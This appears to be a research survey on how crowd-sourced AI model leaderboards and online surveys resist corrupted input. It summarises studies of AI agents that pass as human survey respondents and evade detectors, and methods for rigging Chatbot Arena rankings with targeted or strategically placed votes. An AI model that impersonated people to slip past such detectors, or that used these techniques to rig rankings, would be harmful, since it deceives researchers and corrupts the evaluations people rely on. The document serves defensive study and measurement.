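Attackers can use AI to imitate human respondents. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) compared human answers to three real surveys with answers generated by several AI models. Existing detectors readily caught simple uses of AI, but did little better than chance against agents that played a whole respondent with a consistent persona. These agents still left traces in their behaviour, and combining several of these traces raised the area under the ROC curve, a detection score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by an average of 0.14 over the best existing detector. However,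 targeted prompts could remove individual traces, so detection rates may fall once attackers know the test.

### How common automated respondents are

Estimates of the corrupted share vary widely with the platform and the definition of corruption. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, which recruit paid participants. They suspected chatbot use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Their evidence included pasted text and other browser activity, but they could not confirm which answers an AI had written.

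Estimates depend heavily on the definition used, as a frequently cited figure of 45% shows. The preprint *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports evidently AI-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions. The published version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Xu and Malkin treat this figure as an upper limit, because people may copy text for other reasons.

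A study by the company Prolific found far less automation. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In a test, the tool had correctly classified all 125 AI-completed surveys and all 124 human ones. But 124 human surveys are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 2.4% at 95% confidence, so the flags at the 12 companies could all be false alarms. The AI-completed surveys came from only five agents, so the test is little evidence that the tool would catch an agent built to avoid it. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and had not let outside researchers check the tool.

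In their preprint *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) examined seven platforms using tests that had separated verified humans from three AI agents. They report that the results varied widely between platforms. An estimate from one platform is therefore weak evidence about another.

Researchers also disagree about how much Westwood's demonstration proves. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), the Prolific study, distinguishes what agents can do from how widely people deploy them. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues add that an agent on a managed platform must build a credible account history as well as pass each survey's checks. One of these researchers works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. An attacker may be able to buy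 an account history, though. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (Association for Psychological Science, 2026) describes Facebook posts in which people trade Mechanical Turk worker IDs.

None of these percentages can be used as ε in a contest between AI models. Paid respondents mostly cheat to save time, and a person who pastes in an AI-written comment may still have voted honestly. Someone who wants a model to win has a stronger reason to evade detection and target the closest contests. It is safer to treat ε as an assumption, show the result for several values, and report the value at which the winner could change (2*s* − 1 for forged votes between two models). Some certificates need no estimate of ε because they give the number of false votes a ranking can withstand.

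### A manager who checks a few items

If half or more of the raters may be hostile, no analysis of the votes alone is enough, but a small number of trusted judgments can change this. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies a crowd that rates many items for a manager who wants to find the best ones. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning they make independent errors and roughly agree with the manager about which items are better. The others can collude, and α may be well below one half.

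Without the manager, the mirror argument would apply, because hostile raters could copy the reliable ones with the items shuffled. The manager's own ratings show which group to believe. The method works as follows:

1. Each rater scores a small random selection of the items.
2. An algorithm fills in the gaps by choosing a list of top items for every rater. It fits the recorded scores as well as it can, while limiting how many different patterns the lists can follow. Reliable raters should therefore end up with similar lists.
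3. The manager rates some items picked at random.
4. The algorithm finds the fraction α of raters whose lists agree best with the manager's ratings, and averages their lists.
5. It converts the average into a definite selection.

Step 2 relies on reliable raters forming one large cluster. At most 1/α separate clusters of that size can exist, or two if α is 0.4, so the manager only has to tell a few clusters apart. The manager rates after everyone else, so hostile raters can't adapt to the manager's ratings.

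Let β be the fraction of items to select and *t* the loss in average quality that the manager will accept, on a scale from 0 to 1. With as many items as raters, the method succeeds with 99% probability if each rater scores on the order of

1/(βα³*t*⁴)

items, and the manager scores on the order of

log(1/(αβ*t*))/(β*t*²).

Neither number depends on the size of the crowd, so the manager does no more work for ten million items than for ten thousand. Both can still be large. If 40% of raters are reliable and the manager wants the top tenth of the items with a loss of at most 0.1, the formulas give about 1.6 million ratings per rater and 5,500 for the manager, ignoring unknown constants. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number of ratings per rater is probably not optimal, but they show that the manager's number is close to the minimum when α is no larger than β.

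The method is meant for large collections. A developer with ten candidate models could assess them directly with far fewer than 5,500 ratings. The method is more relevant when the developer wants to pick the best from thousands of individual answers.

### How small the honest share can be

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, found the exact limit for a related problem. Suppose a crowd judges many items that each have a right answer, such as which of two answers to a prompt is correct. Each rater judges *r* random items, and an honest rater gets each one right with probability *p*, independently. Given the true answers to a fixed number of random items, an analyst can recover nearly all the others if the honest share α is greater than

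1/(2*p*)^*r*.

If the honest share is at or below this limit, hostile raters can make every combination of verdicts equally common, so the crowd's data contain no information. When each rater judges one item, the condition is α > 1/(2*p*), or ε < 1 − 1/(2*p*), the same limit as for forged votes. When each rater judges ten items and honest raters make no errors, the honest share must exceed only 1 in 1,024. If honest raters are right 60% of the time (*p* = 0.60), it must exceed about 16%.

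The number of raters the method needs grows like the number of items raised to the power *r*, where *r* is the number of items each rater judges. At *p* = 0.60, *r* must be at least four for the method to tolerate a hostile majority, so 1,000 items would require on the order of a trillion raters.

Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, use trusted answers to remove hostile raters. If 80% of the raters are hostile and honest raters never err, any majority larger than 80% must include honest raters and therefore be right. When the majority is smaller, the manager checks its answer against a trusted one and removes the raters who were wrong. Hostile raters must either answer correctly or risk removal. But the guarantee holds only if honest raters err less than α/16 of the time, where α is the share of raters who are honest. When 20% are honest, that limit is 1.25%.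 In a 60–40 contest between models, 40% of honest votes go against the better model, far more than this method allows.

### Short lists and verified data

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes two general ways to learn from a crowd with an honest minority. In list-decodable learning, the algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. This works because false data that resemble the honest data do little damage, while false data that differ from them form a separate cluster. In semi-verified learning, the analyst also has a few observations known to come from the honest distribution and uses them to choose an answer.

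Each method can be turned into the other. To choose among *m* listed answers, the analyst needs on the order of log *m* verified observations. Conversely, if *k* verified observations are enough to find the answer, the analyst can draw random groups of *k* from the untrusted data and list the answer computed from each group. With α = 0.4 and *k* = 3, about one group in sixteen is entirely honest, so a list from a few dozen groups will probably contain a good answer.

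A list can be correct but too rough to help. For an average, Charikar and colleagues guarantee an error of order σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors, where σ is the standard deviation. If ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and α is 0.4, the error is about 16 points before constants, which is much larger than the gap between most leading models. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) improves the accuracy of such lists, and notes that rough lists also led to large errors after verified data was used to choose from them.

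For a choice between two models, the short list is "A or B", which the analyst knew before anyone voted, so the choice depends entirely on the trusted comparisons. The log *m* rule also assumes that the listed answers differ enough for a verified observation to distinguish them easily, which is not true of models with nearly equal win probabilities.

### Settling a 60–40 contest with trusted comparisons

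If honest people prefer A by 60% to 40%, about 65 independent trusted comparisons give A a 95% chance of winning a majority, and about 130 give it a 99% chance. A developer who also wants statistical evidence that A is ahead needs about 260 comparisons for a 90% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level. These numbers don't depend on the size of the untrusted crowd or on how much of it is hostile.

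For a single contest this clear, the developer can ignore the crowd, because using the trusted comparisons to vet the raters would take more effort than using them to settle the contest. If honest votes on each prompt are independent, an honest rater agrees with a trusted judge 52% of the time, and an attacker who always votes for B agrees 40% of the time. Telling the two apart with a 5% error rate in each direction takes about 180 shared prompts per rater. A subtler attacker could also match the honest rater's 52%.

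Picking the better model takes many more trusted comparisons when the models are close. A 99% chance of picking correctly takes about 540 comparisons if the better model's win probability is 0.55, and about 150,000 if it is 0.503. A crowd can supply that many votes, but at 0.503 its result is safe only if attackers forged less than 0.6% of them. Using trusted comparisons to check for so small a distortion would take about as many as picking the better model directly.

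The developer can still use the crowd's votes to limit how bad a wrong choice could be. In the contest where A received 54% of recorded votes, if at most 10% of the votes are forged, A's share of the honest votes is between 48.9% and 60%. If the developer chooses A and is wrong, honest voters prefer B by at most 51.1% to 48.9%. Many developers would accept that risk rather than pay for the roughly 11,000 trusted comparisons needed to detect so small a difference.

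Crowd votes can also narrow a large field. Suppose there are ten candidates, and the developer is confident that attackers forged at most 20% of the votes in any pairing. If a candidate receives less than 40% of a large number of recorded votes in a pairing, it must be the worse of the two. If this eliminates seven candidates, three pairs remain, and 130 trusted comparisons for each come to 390, compared with 5,850 for all 45 original pairs. This is the two-model version of returning a short list and choosing from it with verified data, although it still depends on a limit for ε.

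All of these numbers hold only if the trusted judges share the preferences of the people the model will serve. Charikar and colleagues define verified data as coming from the honest distribution itself, and judgments from a developer's own staff may not fit that definition. If staff prefer A by 60% to 40% but honest users prefer B by 55% to 45%, collecting more staff comparisons makes the wrong choice more likely.

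## Ranking more than two models

Two models can be ranked in only two ways, but ten can be ranked in 3,628,800. Rankings have no natural order from low to high, so the median ranking can't be defined as the middle one. The median of a set of numbers is also the value with the smallest total distance to them, and this definition works for rankings too, given a way to measure the distance between two rankings.

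The usual measure is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. The rankings A, B, C and B, C, A order A and B differently, and also A and C, but both put B above C, so their distance is 2. Dividing by the total number of pairs gives a figure between 0 and 1, in this case 2/3. The Kemeny ranking, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, is the order with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the raters' rankings.

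### A majority cycle

Suppose 100 honest raters each rank three models. Forty choose A, B, C, another 35 choose B, C, A, and the other 25 choose C, A, B. Then A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. No order agrees with all three majorities, although every rater's own ranking is consistent. The Kemeny ranking is the order with the fewest disagreements:

| Order | Raters who disagree on A and B | On B and C | On A and C | Total |
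|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 35 | 25 | 60 | 120 |
| B, C, A | 65 | 25 | 40 | 130 |
| B, A, C | 65 | 25 | 60 | 150 |
| C, A, B | 35 | 75 | 40 | 150 |
| A, C, B | 35 | 75 | 60 | 170 |
| C, B, A | 65 | 75 | 40 | 180 |

The winning order is A, B, C, which goes against only the smallest majority, but B, C, A is close behind. If attackers replace three of the A, B, C rankings with B, C, A, the two orders' totals become 126 and 124, and A falls from first to last. In a cycle, two very different orders can be nearly tied even when no two models are. Here, the narrowest majority between any two models was 60 to 40.

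Raters can vote on pairs of models instead of ranking them all, provided every pair gets some votes. *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions* (Goibert, Clémençon and colleagues, 2022) shows that an order's total distance from the raters' rankings depends only on the share of raters who prefer each model in each pair. If the majorities contain no cycles or ties, the Kemeny ranking follows all of them, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models that beat it. With cycles, finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, and no known method is fast for every large set of models.

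### The breakdown function for rankings

A ranking can't become infinitely wrong, so Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, measure its robustness with a breakdown function. If *p* is the honest distribution of rankings, *T* is the median and *r* is the chosen distance, this is the smallest ε for which some distribution *q* satisfies

TV(*p*, *q*) ≤ ε and *d*(*T*(*p*), *T*(*q*)) ≥ *r*,

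where TV is the total variation distance, the share of rankings that attackers must replace to turn *p* into *q*.

Computing this exactly is hard, so the paper gives a lower and an upper bound. Let κ be the Kemeny ranking and *L*(σ) the average distance between the order σ and the raters' rankings. As shares of rankings replaced, the bounds are

lower bound = ½ × min<sub>σ</sub> max<sub>ν</sub> [*L*(σ) − *L*(ν)] / *d*(σ, ν)

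upper bound = ½ × min<sub>σ</sub> max<sub>ν</sub> [*L*(σ) − *L*(ν)] / [*d*(κ, σ) − *d*(κ, ν)].

In both bounds, σ runs over the orders at least *r* away from κ. In the lower bound, ν runs over all other orders, and in the upper bound, it runs over those closer to κ than *r*. The attackers need some distant order σ to overtake its rivals. The numerator is the lead that a rival ν has over σ, and the denominator reflects how fast replaced rankings can reduce that lead. In the lower bound, each replacement reduces the lead by as much as any replacement could.

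The upper bound comes from one attack, which replaces rankings identical to κ with the exact reverse of κ. The bound is valid only if enough raters submitted κ itself, a condition that is hard to meet with ten models, which can be ordered in millions of ways.

(The formulas in the paper lack the factor of one half. Its proofs count both the weight that attackers remove and the weight that they add, so replacing 10% of the rankings counts as 20%.)

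In the three-model cycle, the order B, C, A has 10 more disagreements than the order A, B, C across 100 raters and three pairs, so the difference in *L* is 1/30. The distance between the two orders is 2/3. Both bounds are therefore ½ × (1/30)/(2/3), or 2.5%, which is consistent with the three replaced rankings out of 100. For two models, the formulas reduce to the margin δ, the limit for flipped votes. When the raters are unanimous, the formulas give one half.

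### Near-ties

Real crowds can be much closer to the first case than the last. In an example with four items, Goibert and colleagues found that corrupting less than 5% of the distribution could reverse more than half of the pairs in the Kemeny ranking. By the count used here, that corruption is less than 2.5% of the rankings.

Changing the distance does not reliably make the median more robust. They also considered medians based on the squared differences between ranks (Spearman's rho) and on the absolute differences (Spearman's footrule), and none of the three medians was the most robust for every size of change. They plotted only lower bounds for these two, so the comparison shows the robustness each one guarantees but not exactly where it fails.

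The distribution of honest opinion matters more. When raters are almost indifferent between all the items, a small attack can reverse the Kemeny ranking. When nearly all of them submit the same ranking, only a large attack can change anything. If nearly all raters submit one of two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbours, the overall order is very stable, but a small attack can still swap those two. Attackers may only want to put their model just above a close competitor, and a small attack can do that in this case.

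### Reporting tied groups

Goibert and colleagues recommend leaving close items tied, which gives a ranking of groups, with a strict order between groups and none within them. There are about 102 million such rankings of ten models, so instead of searching for the best one, they start from an ordinary ranking, such as Kemeny's, and merge neighbours into groups.

The analyst first sets a threshold θ, the largest departure from a 50–50 split that a group may contain. A simple method merges the most evenly matched neighbours first and continues until no permitted merge remains. The method they prefer, Downward Merge, works in the opposite direction:

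1. Find every run of neighbouring groups in which no pair of items departs from 50–50 by more than θ.
2. Among these runs, choose the one containing the most uneven pair, and merge everything in it.
3. Repeat until no run qualifies.

Suppose the Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, D. Raters prefer C to D 51% of the time, B to C 52% of the time and B to D 70% of the time, and A is well ahead of all three. With θ at two percentage points, the simple method ties C with D, while Downward Merge ties B with C. Neither can tie B, C and D together, because raters prefer B to D too strongly. Downward Merge can produce groupings that the simple method does not produce at any θ.

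In tests with four items, Downward Merge with θ at five points made the result far more robust when opinion was concentrated on two neighbouring rankings. Robustness came close to its maximum, and the result described the raters' views almost as well as the Kemeny ranking did. Random distributions from a standard ranking model gave similar gains. There was no gain when raters were nearly unanimous or nearly indifferent. The size of the gain may not carry over to a leaderboard, because the first group of distributions was hand-picked and the tests used only four items.

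Part of the gain comes from how the paper measures failure. It counts an attack as a failure only if the attack reverses a strict order, not if it turns a tie into one. A useless ranking that puts every model in a single group can therefore never fail.

Merging close items also leaves some nearly tied items in different groups. In the example, Downward Merge reports A, then B and C tied, then D, which puts C strictly above D although only 51% of the rankings place C above D. If attackers replace slightly more than 1% of the rankings to reverse that pair, the result changes to A, then B, then C and D tied.

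An analyst who wants a guarantee can reverse the rule and separate two groups only if every pair across the boundary is safe. Under the 2*s* − 1 limit for forged votes, a recorded majority above 55% is safe when 10% of the votes are forged. The ranking in the example then becomes A, followed by B, C and D tied. This ranking omits the clear 70% preference for B over D, but the analyst can publish that separately.

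### Borda, Copeland and Bradley–Terry

Most leaderboards use simpler rules than Kemeny's. The Borda count ranks models by their average position, or equivalently by the average share of raters who prefer them to each rival. The Copeland method scores each model by the number of rivals it beats by majority minus the number that beat it. The Borda ranking is the median under Spearman's rho, and its total Kendall tau distance from the raters' rankings is at most five times that of the Kemeny ranking.

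The three rules give three different results for the cycle. Kemeny puts A first. Borda puts B first, because B gets 110 pairwise preferences against 105 for A and 85 for C. Copeland ties all three models, since each beats one rival and loses to the other. Attackers can put A ahead of B under Borda by replacing two rankings, and can change the Kemeny ranking by replacing three. They need to replace ten to break Copeland's tie, because the narrowest majority is 60 to 40.

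The rules agree if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if raters prefer A to B and B to C, their preference for A over C is at least as strong as either of the other two. The Bradley–Terry model always has this property, so it can't represent a cycle. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model describes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 win probabilities with only *n* − 1 free numbers. For 100 AI models, that is 99 numbers for 4,950 pairs.

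This economy lets the model estimate pairs that nobody has compared, but it also lets votes on one pair affect the order of another. Suppose each pair of three models has 1,000 votes:

| Pair | Recorded votes | After 31 flips |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 510 to 490 | 510 to 490 |
| A and C | 600 to 400 | 600 to 400 |
| B and C | 590 to 410 | 621 to 379 |

When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry scores rank the models by total wins. At first A has 1,110 wins and B has 1,080, which puts A about 7 Elo points ahead. The attackers then flip 31 votes from C to B. This gives B 1,111 wins and first place, although A's votes are unchanged and A still beats B directly.

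*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the fact that fitting a Bradley–Terry model implicitly ranks by Borda count, a result from Siththaranjan and colleagues. Under Borda count, supporters of A can help it overtake B by voting for C over B, even if they think B is better than C.

Those 31 flips would not change the Kemeny or Copeland rankings, because they change no majority. But both methods are easier to attack through votes between A and B. Flipping 11 of those votes reverses the majority, while reversing the order under Bradley–Terry takes 16 because A's better record against C also counts. Votes on other pairs can sometimes affect Kemeny too. In the majority cycle, switching six A-versus-C votes from A to C is enough to put B above A.

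Borda can be the hardest rule to manipulate when attackers have fewer options. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) studies leaderboards in which test tasks replace raters. A developer cheats by training a model on the data of chosen tasks, which lifts it to the top of those tasks but leaves its rivals in the same order. On a suite of 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the developer of the median model had to cheat on 22 tasks for it to lead by mean win rate, which is equivalent to Borda when no scores are tied. The number was 13 under the mean score and 12 under the median score or pairwise majority.

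These figures describe a typical model, and a close runner-up would need fewer tasks. Unlike in the vote example, the developer cannot choose how rivals do against each other, whereas attackers who vote on a public site can do so if they can recognise the models.

### Ranking without a central server

*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) tested Borda and Copeland on networks where no one collects all the rankings. Each participant starts with one ranking in numerical form. At each step two neighbours average their numbers, and eventually all participants hold nearly the same average and can each calculate the result. Attackers may start with a false ranking, but the analysis assumes that they then average honestly.

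The paper guarantees that the result stays the same as long as the share of corrupted feedback does not exceed a certain limit. For Copeland, this limit is proportional to the smallest margin between any pair of models, and for Borda, to the smallest gap between any two models' scores. Both guarantees weaken as the number of models grows.

For the robustness test, 3,000 agents ranked seven items. Honest rankings came from a Mallows model, in which each additional pair in the wrong order made a ranking 0.6 times as likely. The attackers all ranked the items in the exact reverse of the true order. In this set-up, Copeland is guaranteed to withstand only about 1.4% attackers and Borda about 1.6%, but both withstood much more. Early in the averaging, Copeland broke at a lower share of attackers than Borda, but its errors were smaller than Borda's once the false rankings had spread through the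 network.

The Mallows model helps explain this pattern. With unlimited agents and complete averaging, 62.5% of honest agents prefer each item to the next, so those majorities disappear at 20% contamination. Copeland then ties the top two items and the bottom two. The ties spread until all seven items are level at about 35%, and Copeland first ranks a worse item strictly above a better one at about 39%. Borda keeps the exact order up to about 35%, but has reversed it completely by about 37%. Copeland's ties therefore give an early warning, as long as the software reports them. Le Caillec and colleagues broke ties by a fixed arbitrary rule, which can turn a harmless tie into an error.

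### When whole pairs are corrupt

An attacker who replaces complete rankings has the same share of the votes on every pair. If people vote on pairs separately, an attacker can concentrate on a single pair. For example, if a million votes are spread evenly over the 4,950 pairs among 100 models, each pair has about 202. An attacker who adds 203 forged votes to one pair then controls most of the votes on that pair, but only 0.02% of the total.

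*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) studies an extreme case in which some pairs are completely false and the others are clean and follow the Bradley–Terry model. The attackers know the true scores and can change, add or delete pairs. What an analyst can recover depends on the comparison graph, in which each model is a point and a line joins any two models that raters have compared.

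Their example has five items with strengths of 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, where an item's chance of beating another is its share of their combined strength. Raters have compared seven of the ten possible pairs. The attackers falsify only the results for the three pairs that link items 1 and 2 to the rest. All seven results now fit strengths of 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12 perfectly, so no statistical test on these data could detect the attack. Item 1 rises from last place to second, and item 5 falls from first to third, although none of item 5's own comparisons changed.

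With unlimited votes per pair, the true scores can be recovered if and only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, more of the pairs linking the groups are clean than false. The location of false pairs therefore matters more than their total number. If only one pair links two families of models, whoever controls that pair decides how the families rank against each other. Agarwal and colleagues found such weak points in two real data sets, where falsifying one pair made the true scores unrecoverable.

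Comparing randomly chosen pairs of models avoids most weak links. In a large random graph, the scores are recoverable if less than a quarter of each model's pairs are false, but attackers who control more than a quarter can prevent recovery. The limit is a quarter because attackers can divide the models into two halves. About half of each model's pairs are then with models in the other half, and falsifying half of those is enough to prevent recovery. With 100 models and every pair compared, that means falsifying 25 of each model's 99 pairs.

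Their method for finding false pairs uses the odds around a cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must multiply to 1, so a cycle with a different product contains at least one false pair. The algorithm works in three steps:

1. Find all short cycles whose product is too far from 1 for chance to explain.
2. Give each pair a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The scores in each bad cycle must add up to at least 1, those around any one model must stay below a set limit, and the overall total must be as small as possible.
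3. Delete the pairs with high scores and rank the models from the rest.

This method removes suspicious pairs, whereas the filter of Datar and colleagues removes suspicious voters. The proof covers far less corruption than the theoretical limit. Even when raters compare every pair, it holds only if at most 1/125 of each model's pairs are false, which for 100 models is less than one pair. The method did better in experiments with artificial attacks. Its error stayed roughly constant until corruption became heavy, while two standard methods already had significant errors at low rates of corruption.

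The method also depends on honest votes following the Bradley–Terry model, under which the odds around any cycle multiply to 1. In the three-model cycle, the odds are 65/35, 75/25 and 60/40, and their product is about 8.4. The algorithm would therefore treat at least one of those pairs as false, even though all 100 raters were honest.

### One winner, a full order or tied groups

The more an analyst claims, the less corruption the claim survives. Take the four models from the tied-group example, and suppose that 60% of honest raters prefer A to each of the others. If the analyst decides each pair by majority, the limits are:

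| Published claim | Closest pair it depends on | Limit for flipped votes | Limit for forged votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the best | A over any rival, 60% | 10% | 16.7% |
| B is better than D | B over D, 70% | 20% | 28.6% |
| A, B, C, D in that order | C over D, 51% | 1% | 2.0% |
| A first, then B, C and D tied | A over any rival, 60% | 10% | 16.7% |

The limits apply to the share of corrupted votes within each pair of models that the claim depends on, but not to Bradley–Terry scores, which votes on other pairs can also change.

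A developer who only needs the best model gains nothing by publishing a full order, which in this example would fail at about a tenth of the corruption needed to overturn the winner. When the top two models are the closest pair, naming a winner is no safer than giving a full order. For Arena's two leading text models in September 2026, the claim that the first is better fails if 0.3% of votes are flipped. If corruption may exceed that, the strongest supportable result is a top group of two. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) certifies some Arena orderings against about 2,000 forged votes, but it does not certify GPT-4o above Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the orderings are claimed together.

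Someone who has to release one model can still choose from a tied group, using price, speed or a small set of trusted comparisons.

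## How attackers have moved model rankings in tests

Arena has published large samples of its votes, so researchers can test attacks on a copy of the leaderboard. They add, remove or change votes, recalculate the scores and see which models move. These simulations are good evidence of how far false votes move a ranking, but weaker evidence of how many an attacker could cast, because most leave out the site's defences.

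### One percent of all votes can be half of one model's

Suppose a site has 190 models, about as many as Arena had in early 2025, and honest visitors have cast a million votes. Each contest involves two models, so each model appears in about 1% of contests and has about 10,000 votes. If attackers then cast another 10,000 votes, all in contests with one model, they account for about half of that model's votes but only 1% of all votes.

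More generally, let *q* be the share of honest votes that involve the model. If every false vote involves it too, the corrupted share of its votes is

local ε = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)*q*),

where ε is the corrupted share of all votes. With *q* at 1%, an overall share of just 0.1% becomes a local share of 9.1%. That is enough to produce a tie with a rival that honest visitors prefer 55% of the time. An analyst can therefore compare the overall ε with the limits for forged votes only if the attackers spread their votes evenly across pairs. Attackers have every reason not to.

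Random pairing makes this attack laborious because visitors to Arena can't choose which models they get. Attackers who want 10,000 contests with one model have to open about a million and abstain from the rest. They then cast 1% of the votes but open half of all the contests. A site could notice this only if it keeps track of abandoned contests as well as recorded votes.

### Voting only for the target

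In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated this attack on about 1.7 million Arena votes. They first showed that a user can recognise a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time, so hiding the models' names gives limited protection. The simulated attackers recognised their target with a 5% error rate, voted for it whenever they thought they had recognised it, and otherwise abstained.

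| Change in rank | Recorded votes on the model | False votes needed | Contests opened | Share of the model's votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 | 3.4% | 0.04% |
| GPT-4o mini, 4th to 1st | 19,307 | 1,880 | 120,000 | 8.9% | 0.11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 | 6.2% | 0.18% |
| LLaMA 13B, 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 | 13.5% | 0.02% |

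The last two columns are calculated from the study's counts. The local share is between about 30 and 600 times the overall share, and the difference is greatest for LLaMA 13B, which had the fewest votes. Attackers can also vote against a rival. Pushing the leading model down to second place took 557 votes.

New models are especially vulnerable because they have few votes. Arena may also show them more often to collect votes quickly, so attackers spend less time waiting for them to appear. If a new version has 1,000 honest votes, 111 forged ones make up 10% of its total. A developer comparing several new versions therefore relies on the scores that take the fewest forged votes to distort.

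### Voting in every contest

Attackers who abstain from 99% of contests waste most of their effort. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who vote in every contest. Under Bradley–Terry, a vote between two other models can help the target, so these attackers choose the result that most improves the target's score relative to the model just above it.

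Attackers make this choice based on the current standings, so they are adaptive rather than oblivious. Adapting gives them almost no advantage in a single two-way decision, but a leaderboard has thousands of pairs, and attackers can use the standings to see where a vote will help them most.

Min and colleagues also used about 1.7 million votes, on 129 models. In the test most favourable to the attackers, they knew which models they were judging and took part in 20,000 new contests. Voting only for the target raised it by about four places on average, while voting in all 20,000 contests, about 1.2% of the total votes, raised it by about ten. In another test, the attackers raised the target by five or six places even though it never appeared in their contests, so limiting how often one visitor can judge the same model would not stop this attack. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the attackers'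 gain by only about one place.

A more realistic test used 25 models and about 23,000 votes on English prompts, and the attackers had to work out which models they were judging. Attackers with the full record of past votes raised their target model about five places on average, and those with only the public scores raised it about three. Attackers who voted only for the target raised it just under two places, even though the simulation let them recognise it perfectly.

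LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. Publishing them lets outsiders check the ranking, but it also gives attackers the record that made the attack more effective in this test.

A model just below a crowded group can pass many rivals with a small rise in its score, so the number of places gained can exaggerate the change in score. In a later study of about 55 models, Fleisig and colleagues found that the best predictor of how far false votes could move a model was the number of rivals up to 50 points above it. For a developer choosing a single winner, moves into first place matter more than a rise of ten places in the middle of the table.

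### How few votes hold up first place

Another way to test a ranking is to look for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this on several existing public data sets in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change which model ranked first.

Removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first. Both votes were losses to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. In the Bradley–Terry model, a vote's pull on a score is proportional to the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. Suppose the scores give a model a 90% chance of beating a weak rival. A win pulls its score up by 0.1 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.9, so one loss cancels nine wins.

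*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the test to flipped and added votes. The table shows how many changes were enough to replace the leader in each study.

| Data set | Votes | Removals, Huang, Shen and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Flips, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
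| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| WebDev Arena (web design) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| Vision Arena (images) | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Testing every set of votes would take far too long, so both studies estimate each vote's influence, change the most influential votes and recalculate the scores. The recalculation confirms that the changes are enough to alter the ranking, but a smaller set may exist. The gap between 18 and 179 removals for WebDev Arena shows how much the count can depend on the method. Failing to find a small set is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is secure.

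MT-bench rankings were much more stable than those from the crowdsourced data sets. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully designed questions are the likely reason. But MT-bench compares only six models, and larger score gaps between them could also explain the stability, since the study found that sensitivity depends on those gaps. AI judges did not make rankings consistently more or less stable than human judges did. In a set of 49,938 Arena contests judged by an AI model, removing nine contests changed the top-ranked model.

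These counts assume an attacker who can see the whole record and change any vote in it, but outsiders can only add votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that adding nine votes could change the leader of the 57,477-vote data set. However, the site decides which pairs a visitor sees, so outsiders might have to open thousands of contests to cast those nine. The effect also depends heavily on which votes are chosen, since 30 changes picked at random hardly affected the overall order, whereas 30 picked for their influence clearly did.

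The leader can also change easily when the top two models are almost tied. Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore tried a stricter criterion, which required the lower-ranked model to end up far enough ahead that the two confidence intervals didn't overlap. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but the rankings from several data sets could still be reversed within the limit of 5% of all votes.

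### Copied models and chosen prompts

Fleisig and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on more than 100,000 Arena votes. In the first, they added up to 10,000 strategic votes, about 10% of the total, which raised some models by up to 20 places. Gains of two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes. The other two attacks can work even if every vote is honest.

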